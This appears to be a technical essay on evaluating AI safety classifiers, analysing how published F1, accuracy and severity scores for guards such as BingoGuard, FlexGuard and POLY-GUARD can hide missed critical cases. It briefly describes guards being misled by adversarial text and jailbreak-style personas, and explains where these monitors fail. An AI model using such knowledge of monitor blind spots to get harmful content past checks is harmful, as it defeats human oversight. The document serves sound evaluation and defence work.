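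BingoGuard flags 79% of harmful responses overall, but only 19.3% of those at level 1. If only levels 2 to 4 count as harmful, the overall rate rises to about 89%. The low level-1 rate is partly deliberate, since Yin and colleagues left level-1 responses out of the training data for detection. Including them hurt performance on other benchmarks, whose policies may count such content as safe.

The test set contains no level-0 responses, so a program that flagged everything would score 100% in every column. Yin and colleagues also test BingoGuard on public datasets that include safe responses, but they report the results as F1 (for example, 80.1% on WildGuardTest and 86.4% on BeaverTails), which combines false alarms and misses into one number.

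The detection rates also come from BingoGuard's yes-or-no answer. BingoGuard assigns severity levels in a separate task with its own prompt, and the published measure for that task is F1 at each level. Its F1 at level 4 is 80.9%. Level 4 is the highest level, so any error on a level-4 response is under-grading. But a classifier could get the same F1 by grading 83 of the 259 level-4 responses too low and never giving a 4 to anything else, or by grading all 259 correctly and giving a 4 to about 122 milder responses. In the first case, the level-4 F1 would be the same whether the 83 responses were graded 3 or 0.

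Training BingoGuard to grade severity did little to improve its detection, although the paper's abstract claims it helps significantly. In the ablation experiment, the detection rate was 79.2% with severity training and 78.9% without it. On public datasets, the model without severity training did slightly better. Learning detection did improve severity grading. A model trained only on severity had an average F1 of 69.3% across the levels, compared with 78.4% for the model trained on both.

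### Working backwards from three averages

Wang and colleagues report exact accuracy, within-one accuracy and MAE, which together are more informative than any one alone. They don't publish recall by level.

A reader can work out from Classifier A's accuracy, within-one accuracy and MAE that it confused benign and critical transcripts eight times, though not in which direction. Its accuracy of 97.4% means it made 26 errors in 1,000 transcripts. Its within-one accuracy of 99.2% means eight of those were off by more than one step, so the other 18 were off by one. Its MAE of 0.042 means all the errors add up to 42 steps. Subtracting 18 leaves 24 steps for the eight larger errors, an average of three each. Three steps is the largest possible error on a scale from 0 to 3, so all eight must be swaps between benign and critical.

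The largest SafeAtlas classifier, with 8 billion parameters, has an exact accuracy of 71.50%, a within-one accuracy of 96.60% and an MAE of 0.3260 on 5,000 items. The same steps give:

- 3,575 correct grades, 1,255 errors of one level and 170 errors of two or more.
- A total distance of 1,630 levels, of which the one-level errors use up 1,255. That leaves 375 for the other 170.
- If those 170 were all two levels off, they would account for 340. The remaining 35 mean that at most 35 items were three or more levels off.

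The benchmark treats the bottom two levels as safe, so an "unsafe core" item graded safe is at least three levels off. This means that at most 35 of the 900 "unsafe core" items (3.9%) can have been graded safe, and at most 17 can have received the lowest grade. The true figures may be much lower, since some or all of the errors of three or more levels could be false alarms.

This bound is weaker for images, because only 100 of the 900 items are images and all 35 errors could be among them. The classifier does seem to perform worse on images, where its F1 for unsafe content is 73.5%, compared with 95.4% on requests and 93.2% on responses.

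The method also fails for the less extreme levels. An item in the middle level, "boundary uncertain", counts as unsafe, but if the classifier grades it one level too low, it counts as safe. Hundreds of the 1,255 one-level errors could be misses of this kind.

Wang and colleagues print a confusion matrix for harm categories but not for severity. It shows, for example, that the classifier mistook fraud for a violation of personal property 25 times. The category matrix has 225 cells, while a severity matrix would need 25 cells.

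### One score and three thresholds

FlexGuard gives each item a risk score from 0 to 100, and each platform picks a cutoff. Ding and colleagues suggest 20 for a strict platform, 40 for a moderate one and 60 for a loose one, or a cutoff tuned on validation data. With tuned cutoffs, FlexGuard's F1 scores for strict, moderate and loose platforms are 84.0%, 83.1% and 78.3% on prompts, and 75.8%, 82.7% and 82.4% on responses.

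Reporting F1 at several thresholds is a real improvement on reporting it at one. For classifiers A and B, it gives:

| Lowest level that counts as harmful | F1 for A | F1 for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.52 |

The last row clearly shows A's weakness on critical transcripts. But A would still score 0.33 if it had graded the eight critical transcripts it missed 2 instead of 0, so the row doesn't distinguish misgrading a transcript from missing it.

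A classifier can also get a high F1 score on FlexBench while missing the most severe prompts. The benchmark includes 1,000 benign prompts and 250 in each of the other four tiers. Suppose a classifier for a strict platform lets through all 250 extreme prompts and makes no other mistake. Its F1 would be 1,500 / (1,500 + 250), or 85.7%, which is higher than FlexGuard's 84.0%, the best score in the comparison.

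The loose setting is more demanding because only the high and extreme tiers count as harmful. FlexGuard's score of 78.3% means it missed at most 178 of those 500 prompts. If all 178 were extreme, it would be missing 71% of that tier. The errors are very unlikely to fall that way, but the published scores don't rule it out. With 250 prompts in each tier, recall by tier would show how the misses are distributed.

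F1 also hides the opposite failure, flagging too much. A program that flagged every item on the strict setting would score 2,000 / 3,000, or 66.67%, which is exactly LlamaGuard3's published score there for both prompts and responses. On the moderate setting, flagging everything would score 54.55%, which is exactly WildGuard's score for responses. With its ordinary yes-or-no answers, WildGuard scores 77.54% there.

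Tuning most likely pushed these guards' cutoffs so low that they flagged everything. Such a guard would catch every extreme item, but it would also flag harmless text such as a thank-you note. Reporting a false-positive rate next to each F1 would have shown this.

FlexGuard's training doesn't favor caution in either direction. During reinforcement learning, its reward for the risk score is:

Reward = 2 − 4 × |predicted score − target score| / (largest possible error for that target)

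An item with a target of 95 that is scored 0 gets a reward of −2, and so does an item with a target of 5 that is scored 100. The formula penalizes the same error less near the ends of the scale, where the largest possible error is bigger. A score that is 20 points too low reduces the reward by 1.6 if the target is 50, but by only 0.84 if the target is 95. A second reward, for naming the right category of harm, is the same whichever way the error goes.

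Ding and colleagues included one safeguard against under-grading when they prepared the training data. They rescaled the LLM-supplied target scores so that any item labeled "unsafe" in its original dataset has a target of at least 30, which is enough to put it above the strict cutoff but not the moderate one.

### Severity as a property of the category

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), also called GuardSet-X, is a benchmark of more than 100,000 items that an LLM wrote to either break or follow rules from over 150 real policy documents. The items have risk categories but no severity grades, so severity can be considered only by comparing categories.

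That comparison uses the part of the benchmark based on the EU's AI Act. Eight categories cover practices that the Act bans, such as subliminal manipulation. The others cover practices under looser rules, such as bias in insurance. Kang and colleagues took harmful items that five leading guards had all caught, added text meant to mislead a guard, and measured how often each guard then called them safe. Overall, the rate ranged from 31.5% for WildGuard to 78.1% for LLM Guard, a guard built on GPT-4o. The guards made this error less often on the banned practices, where WildGuard's rate was close to zero. Kang and colleagues think this is because these harms are easier to recognize.

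The finding is reassuring, but it covers only items that all five guards had caught to begin with. WildGuard misses about 27% of the harmful items in this part of the benchmark even without misleading text. The legal status of a practice is also only a rough guide to the severity of a single item. For example, a clumsy attempt at subliminal advertising falls under a ban, but it would do less harm than a market manipulation scheme that ruined thousands of people.

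POLY-GUARD reports recall and false-positive rates for 19 guards, so it shows the direction of errors more clearly. On social media content, average precision was 0.701 and average recall was 0.479. Because the benchmark has equal numbers of safe and unsafe items, these averages suggest more misses than false alarms. Kang and colleagues call this a "conservative bias", though a safety team wouldn't consider a guard conservative if it missed about half of all violations.

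Category scores can also reveal gaps. For rules based on Instagram's policies, the guards' average F1 was 0.715 on hate speech but 0.273 on identity misrepresentation. These scores are more useful to a team worried about one particular harm than a "level 3" score across all topics would be.

### Yes-or-no evaluations

Most comparisons of guards don't use severity levels. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* is a careful example. The company, which tests AI models, partnered with NVIDIA and included NVIDIA's own guards in the comparison. It describes the analysis as independent. Each guard received the same 7,232 prompts from three public datasets. The main score is average F1, but separate charts show recall and specificity (the share of safe content that a guard allows).

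The main score gives each dataset equal weight. The smallest, XSTest, has 450 prompts, many of which sound dangerous but are harmless. The largest, ToxicChat, has 5,083, so one XSTest prompt counts about 11 times as much as one ToxicChat prompt. Equal weighting keeps the largest dataset from dominating the score, but the resulting prompt weights don't reflect harm.

Artificial Analysis advises social platforms to favor specificity, and clinical or child-safety products, where "a single miss can be unacceptable", to favor recall. The advice is sound, and recall and specificity are the right metrics for following it, but neither reflects how severe the missed items are. The company thinks these benchmarks should next cover AI agents, images and audio, custom policies, and cost, but it doesn't list severity.

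Some developers publish less about their classifiers' errors. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) covers two models that read a policy and label content according to it. The larger model has an F1 of 82.9% on OpenAI's own moderation dataset and 79.3% on ToxicChat. According to Artificial Analysis, about 7% of ToxicChat's prompts, or roughly 356, are toxic. An F1 of 79.3% could result from 122 misses and no false alarms, or from 186 false alarms and no misses.

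OpenAI also tested the models on several policies at once, counting an answer as correct only if the labels for every policy were right. The larger model was correct on 46.3% of inputs. That could still mean high accuracy on each policy, about 93% if there were ten policies and the errors were independent. The measure doesn't show whether a wrong answer missed a serious violation or added a needless flag.

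The same document has tables of safety scores for topics such as self-harm and extremism. These scores measure how the models behave when used as chatbots, which OpenAI advises against, and should not be read as recall by category.

### Classifiers in daily use

Published scores are harder to interpret when a classifier is one part of a larger system. OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner, a relative of gpt-oss-safeguard, got all the policy labels right for 52.2% of inputs on the same test. In practice, smaller and faster classifiers decide which content it assesses, much like the probe that screens Claude's traffic. OpenAI doesn't report recall for these classifiers, so the recall of the whole system is unknown.

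OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background so that users don't have to wait, and the accuracy score doesn't show how often a correct verdict comes too late.

Microsoft's content safety service returns severity levels, but Kang and colleagues scored it as a yes-or-no classifier. Its recall was between 10.7% and 13.2% on social media content and never above 2.6% in the other domains. Much of the low recall is probably because a general content filter isn't built to enforce rules on, say, legal filings. But the yes-or-no score discards the severity grades, so it doesn't show how many of the missed items the service had graded as mildly harmful.

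Anthropic's self-assessment study is more useful here, because it reports detection separately for high-priority conversations, though only relative to another classifier's verdicts.

### What each evaluation publishes

None of the six evaluations below includes a penalty matrix. *IyawoBench v2.0*, the test on Nigerian clinic patients, shows that publishing one is practical. The last column gives the share of the most severe items that the system treated as harmless, or the highest share consistent with its published scores.

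| System or test | Published by | Direction of error | Recall by level | Penalty matrix | Most severe items treated as harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BingoGuard | Yin and colleagues | Misses only | Yes, for detection | No | About 3.3% |
| SafeAtlas classifier (8 billion parameters) | Wang and colleagues | No | No | No | At most 3.9% |
| FlexGuard | Ding and colleagues | No | No | No, only a symmetric training reward | At most 71% (prompts, loose setting) |
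| POLY-GUARD | Kang and colleagues | Yes | By category only | No | Unknown |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | No | No levels | No | Unknown |
| Guardrail benchmark | Artificial Analysis | Yes | No levels | No | Unknown |

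## What a handful of severe test cases can prove

BingoGuard's miss rate of about 3.3% on the most severe responses comes from roughly nine misses out of 259. Nine misses would be unsurprising if the true rate were anywhere between about 1.6% and 6.5%. There is much less evidence about classifiers A and B, because only ten of their 1,000 test transcripts are critical. Classifier A missed eight of the ten, and B missed none.

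### Intervals for ten cases

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated tests. For A's miss rate on critical transcripts, the interval is 44% to 97%. For B, which had no misses, the one-sided 95% upper limit is 26%. A classifier that misses a quarter of all critical transcripts would still catch ten in a row about 6% of the time.

Ten cases are enough to show that B catches more of these transcripts than A. Both classifiers graded the same ten, and A failed on eight that B caught. If the two classifiers were equally likely to fail, the chance that all eight failures came from the same classifier would be 1 in 128. With only two such failures, the chance would be 1 in 2, which is too high to show a difference between the classifiers.

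The textbook formula for an interval breaks down on samples this small:

Miss rate ± 1.96 × √(miss rate × (1 − miss rate) / number of cases)

The formula gives 55% to 105% for A and 0% to 0% for B, which would mean that ten transcripts had proved B perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tried the formula on simulated tests. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson's method or a simple Bayesian one. For A, these give about 49% to 94% and 48% to 94%, respectively. The 44% to 97% above comes from the Clopper–Pearson method, whose intervals they consider wider than necessary. I would accept the extra width when a release depends on the result.

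Bootstrapping, which resamples the data many times, doesn't help B either, because every resample of ten catches contains ten catches. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against using it on small tests. The paper's accompanying software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would give none for the ten critical transcripts.

### Three hundred critical cases without a miss

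Suppose a team wants to show that B misses fewer than 1% of critical transcripts. If B's true miss rate is p, its chance of catching all of n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The team can rule out a rate of 1% with 95% confidence once a classifier with that rate would have at most a 5% chance of a clean result:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1

The team needs 299 critical transcripts and no misses. Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, the number needed is roughly 3 / p. Statisticians call the reverse calculation the rule of three. After n cases without a miss, the upper limit is about 3 / n. Each miss increases the number of transcripts needed.

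| Miss rate to rule out | Cases needed, no misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

If 1% of transcripts are critical, a team would have to label about 30,000 random transcripts to find 300 critical ones. In the live traffic from the earlier example, where one transcript in 10,000 is critical, the team would have to label three million.

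The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. If the 300 cases are 30 attacks with ten rewordings each, and the classifier treats all rewordings of an attack alike, the team has effectively tested only 30 cases, and the upper limit is 9.5% instead of 1%. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for related questions also fails when the test is small.

### How weights widen the uncertainty

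Giving critical transcripts more weight makes a score depend more on the severity level with the least evidence. The table shows severity-weighted recall for A and B. The brackets show each score's range as the critical miss rate varies across its interval, with results at other levels held fixed.

| Weights for levels 1, 2 and 3 | A | B | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.87 (0.85 to 0.91) | 1.00 (0.97 to 1.00) | 100 |
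| 1, 8, 24 | 0.64 (0.56 to 0.79) | 1.00 (0.88 to 1.00) | 38 |
| 5, 20, 100 | 0.57 (0.47 to 0.75) | 1.00 (0.86 to 1.00) | 32 |

The effective sample size is the square of the summed weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. With weights of 1, 8 and 24, the 100 harmful transcripts give a score about as precise as 38 equally weighted ones would. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pinterest system that shows the effective sample size on its dashboards.

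This isn't a reason to lower the weights, since the equal-weight score is more precise mainly because 60 of the 100 harmful transcripts are at level 1, where errors matter least. B is also still the better choice here despite the uncertainty. Even at the ends of the intervals most favourable to A, the expected total penalty on the test set under the invented matrix is 482 for A and about 340 for B.

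### Oversampling severe cases

A team can get more critical cases by sampling more heavily where it expects to find them, then correcting for the uneven sampling. At Pinterest, an item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with a risk score from existing safety models. Each sampled item counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so the estimate still describes what users see. A small minimum weight keeps items with low risk scores in the pool. With the same number of labels, Dobi and colleagues found 6 to 11 times as many violations as when they sampled by views alone.

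Some measures, such as recall, don't need the correction. If a team adds 290 critical transcripts drawn at random from all critical transcripts, it can report B's recall on the full 300 as it stands. Precision, F1 and the total penalty do need the correction because they depend on the mix of transcripts. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026) illustrates this dependence with a program that labels every pair of company names a match. Its recall is 100% on two groups of pairs, but its F1 is 98.6% on the group where 97.3% of the pairs match and 18.5% on the one where 10.2% do. If B missed three of the 300 critical transcripts, those misses would add 300 units to its raw penalty. Counting each miss as one-thirtieth restores the original mix and reduces that to 10.

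*AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a test of whether LLMs can spot illicit transactions, uses the same idea to save money. It keeps every illicit transaction and samples two legitimate ones for each. Recall is therefore the same as on the full test set, while precision and F1 are estimates. Even so, that recall only estimates recall on future transactions, because the full test set is itself a sample.

Sampling from separate groups can also make an estimate less variable. In a simulation in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), taking 60 items from each of ten groups reduced the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines groups with risk-based sampling to estimate a classifier's overall error rate. With 100 labels on one image dataset,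 this method's mean squared error was about a ninth of random sampling's. The gain depends on how well the risk score predicts errors. On a breast cancer dataset, risk-based sampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling.

A poor risk score is especially dangerous when a team is estimating recall. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 of 100,000 live transcripts. Reviewers read all 1,000 and find eight critical ones, then read a random 1,000 of the 99,000 it didn't flag. Each transcript in that sample represents 99 unflagged ones. If one is critical, the team estimates that the classifier missed 99 cases and that its recall is about 7%. If none is, the estimated recall is 100%, but the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 300 missed cases, which would put recall below 3%. The team could get more information from the same number of labels by choosing unflagged transcripts that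 a different classifier rates as suspicious, provided the two classifiers tend to miss different cases.

Sampling risky items too heavily creates the same problem. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, weighting items by the fourth power of the risk score instead of the score itself made the interval 2.9 times as wide.

### Synthetic severe cases

Many teams have an LLM write the severe cases they can't find. For the SafeAtlas-VL dataset, models wrote requests and responses about images, and some requests used jailbreak tricks such as invented personas and fictional scenarios. Human reviewers checked 4,500 items, including the images, and found 94.3% correct.

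Correctly labelled cases can still be unrepresentative. Three hundred requests that disguise harm in the same four ways may test only those four disguises. Wang and colleagues also had a second model check each generated item, including whether each request fit its category of harm. A request disguised so well that the checking model didn't recognise the harm could fail that check, although safety teams need to test such requests. For images, the researchers discarded every item on which their two labelling models disagreed. In an agent transcript, the harm may be one command among hundreds of routine ones, and a generated transcript can easily make that command too obvious.

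The 1% limit therefore applies only to the kind of case in the test. If B catches all 290 synthetic critical transcripts and all ten real ones, the upper limit on its miss rate for real ones is still 26%.

### Errors in the reference labels

Suppose someone has wrongly labelled one benign transcript as critical, and B correctly grades it 0.

| Classifier B | Correct label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
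| Accuracy | 92.2% | 92.1% |
| F1 for flagging | 0.800 | 0.797 |
| Critical transcripts flagged | 10 of 10 | 10 of 11 |
| Upper limit on the critical miss rate | 26% | 36% |
| Severity-weighted recall (5, 20, 100) | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Total penalty | 81 | 181 |

Accuracy and F1 barely change, but the total penalty more than doubles.

In live traffic the problem is far worse. Of 100,000 transcripts, ten are critical. If labelers wrongly mark one in 1,000 of the others as critical, they produce about 100 false critical labels. A perfect classifier would then appear to catch only 10 of 110, or 9%. Dobi and colleagues give a formula that corrects a prevalence estimate for such errors, though Pinterest reports the uncorrected figure unless the errors become large enough to matter:

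True prevalence = (measured prevalence − labelers' false-positive rate) / (labelers' recall − labelers' false-positive rate)

The formula corrects the total but doesn't identify which labels are wrong, so it can't fix a classifier's recall. When Pinterest's numbers jump, the system sends experts the items that most influence the estimate.

Apparent misses are a good place to look for wrong labels. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) ran 66 image classifiers on 50,000 photographs that other researchers had relabelled. Among the photographs that all 66 got wrong, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% overall. Those figures are for images sorted into 1,000 classes, so the rates for safety transcripts could be quite different. But *GLiGuard* (2026), which introduces a safety classifier, gives examples from safety benchmarks where the classifier's answer looks more justified than the reference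 label.

Rechecking only the misses can make the classifier look better than it is, because each correction can only remove a miss. If labelers mark a critical transcript benign and the classifier grades it 0, the result counts as a success and nobody rechecks it. The people who settle disputed labels should therefore also review a random sample of agreements, without seeing the original label or the classifier's grade.

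### Disagreement between neighbouring levels

Labelers probably confuse critical transcripts with level-2 ones more often than with benign ones. In Wang and colleagues' pairwise comparisons, annotators reversed the intended order in 15.8% of pairs one level apart and 5.8% of pairs further apart. When both items had the same level, they judged them equally risky only 67.6% of the time.

Confusing level 2 with level 3 (critical) can make a classifier look better than it is. There are three times as many transcripts at level 2 as at level 3. If labelers mislabel 10% of each level as the other, the group labeled critical will contain nine critical transcripts and three level-2 ones. Classifier A flags every level-2 transcript, so its expected recall on this group is about 40%, twice its recall on the truly critical transcripts.

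A panel or a senior expert can settle each disputed label, which works well when the written policy has a clear answer. When experts have good reasons to disagree, as the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study did, a team can keep the votes and average the penalty over them. Suppose five of nine annotators call a transcript critical and four call it level 2. Under the majority label, the penalty for grading it 0 is 100, but it drops to 20 if one annotator switches from critical to level 2. If the team averages the penalty over the votes, the same switch lowers it only from 64 to 56.

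The votes need to come from people because an LLM's stated confidence correlates only weakly with human agreement. Kang and Mussmann, who also use vote splits to weight each error, found a rank correlation between the two of 0.087 on online comments and 0.249 on photographs of turkeys.

### Harsh and lenient judges

Models supply many of the reference labels too. *PolyGuard* (2025), which presents a moderation tool for 17 languages and is unrelated to POLY-GUARD, used GPT-4o to label two of its test sets. Because the instructions affect the labels, it produced two versions of the labels, each with a different guard's instructions.

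*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured how much LLM judges differ in harshness. The study was pre-registered, so its hypotheses and tests were fixed before data collection. Twelve LLMs graded 977 Brazilian exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest 189 below, a spread of 219 points. Yet all twelve had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56, so correlation barely reflected the differences in harshness. On 1,400 English essays, the judges' averages differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

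A judge's harshness matters a great deal when there is a pass mark. With a mark of 600, one harsh judge failed 56% of all the essays when the human scores would have passed them. Correcting the judge's average with 100 human-scored essays cut that to 10%, but another 16% then passed when they should have failed. A new version of a judge can also be much harsher than the old one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5.

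Sunkavalli could not show that harshness changes which judge agrees best with people. Correcting for harshness reversed the order of 16 pairs of judges, but the largest reversal was 0.029 on quadratic kappa, well within what chance could produce. This is weak evidence of no effect, because the test could only detect reversals above about 0.11, and the best and worst judges were only 0.20 apart. The result also applies only to ranking the judges, not the essays or any systems they might grade.

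Critical recall counts only transcripts that reach level 3, so it depends on how the labelling model assigns severity. If a harsh labelling model moved ten of the level-2 transcripts up to level 3, A's critical recall would rise from 2 of 10 to 12 of 20, while B's would stay at 100%. B would still lead, but A's miss rate would have halved without any change to A.

Sunkavalli limits the findings to essay scoring, and the 219 points can't be converted into severity levels. But there is some evidence of harshness in content moderation. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), the model Haiku labelled 1.25 million news comments and called 22.3% of them toxic. The published error rates imply that only about 8% were toxic by the reference labels. Haiku still missed 35% of those, so a stricter cutoff alone wouldn't fix its labels.

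A shared judge can distort comparisons as well, if it makes different mistakes on different systems. Arawjo shows a case in which a judge with "substantial agreement" with people led to a significant result that was false. The proposed correction uses a smaller set of human labels:

Corrected average = average model score on all items + average of (human score − model score) on the items people also scored

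Rare levels have to be oversampled in the human-labelled set too, because 100 random transcripts from the running example would contain one critical case on average.

### When no critical alerts arrive

Suppose a classifier has graded 100,000 live transcripts and rated none of them critical (level 3). By the rule of three, the rate of critical alerts is below 3 in 100,000. If there are no false alarms, that rate is the prevalence of critical transcripts multiplied by the share of them the classifier grades critical. Zero alerts could therefore mean there were no critical transcripts, or that the classifier missed every one.

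If the team knows from another source that one transcript in 10,000 is critical, the absence of alerts suggests that the classifier misses most critical transcripts. About ten should have passed through, and a classifier that recognises more than 30% of critical transcripts would have had less than a 5% chance of raising no alert.

Medicine has the same problem with side effects. When a study reports that a drug caused no serious harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators advise against using voluntary reports to calculate how common a side effect is. Dobi and colleagues point out that user reports on social media also miss many harms, and they found only a weak correlation between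 confirmed reports and the prevalence they measured.

Measuring recall in deployment therefore requires labels for unflagged traffic, as with Claude's self-assessment. A team can also plant known critical cases, but these only measure recall on similar cases.

### What to print beside a weighted score

The counts and intervals for A and B fit in a small table. Where a classifier made no errors, the table gives a one-sided upper limit.

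| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Severity-weighted recall (1, 8, 24) | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Range across the critical interval | 0.56 to 0.79 | 0.88 to 1.00 |
| Critical transcripts missed | 8 of 10 (44% to 97%) | 0 of 10 (up to 26%) |
| Level-2 transcripts missed | 0 of 30 (up to 10%) | 0 of 30 (up to 10%) |
| Level-1 transcripts missed | 5 of 60 (3% to 18%) | 0 of 60 (up to 5%) |
| False alarms | 10 of 900 (0.5% to 2.0%) | 50 of 900 (4.2% to 7.3%) |

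Evaluators should also report how many of the critical cases are synthetic, how many separate attacks they represent, and who or what labelled them. They should say how many critical labels a second check changed, and whether the people doing that check could see the classifier's grades.
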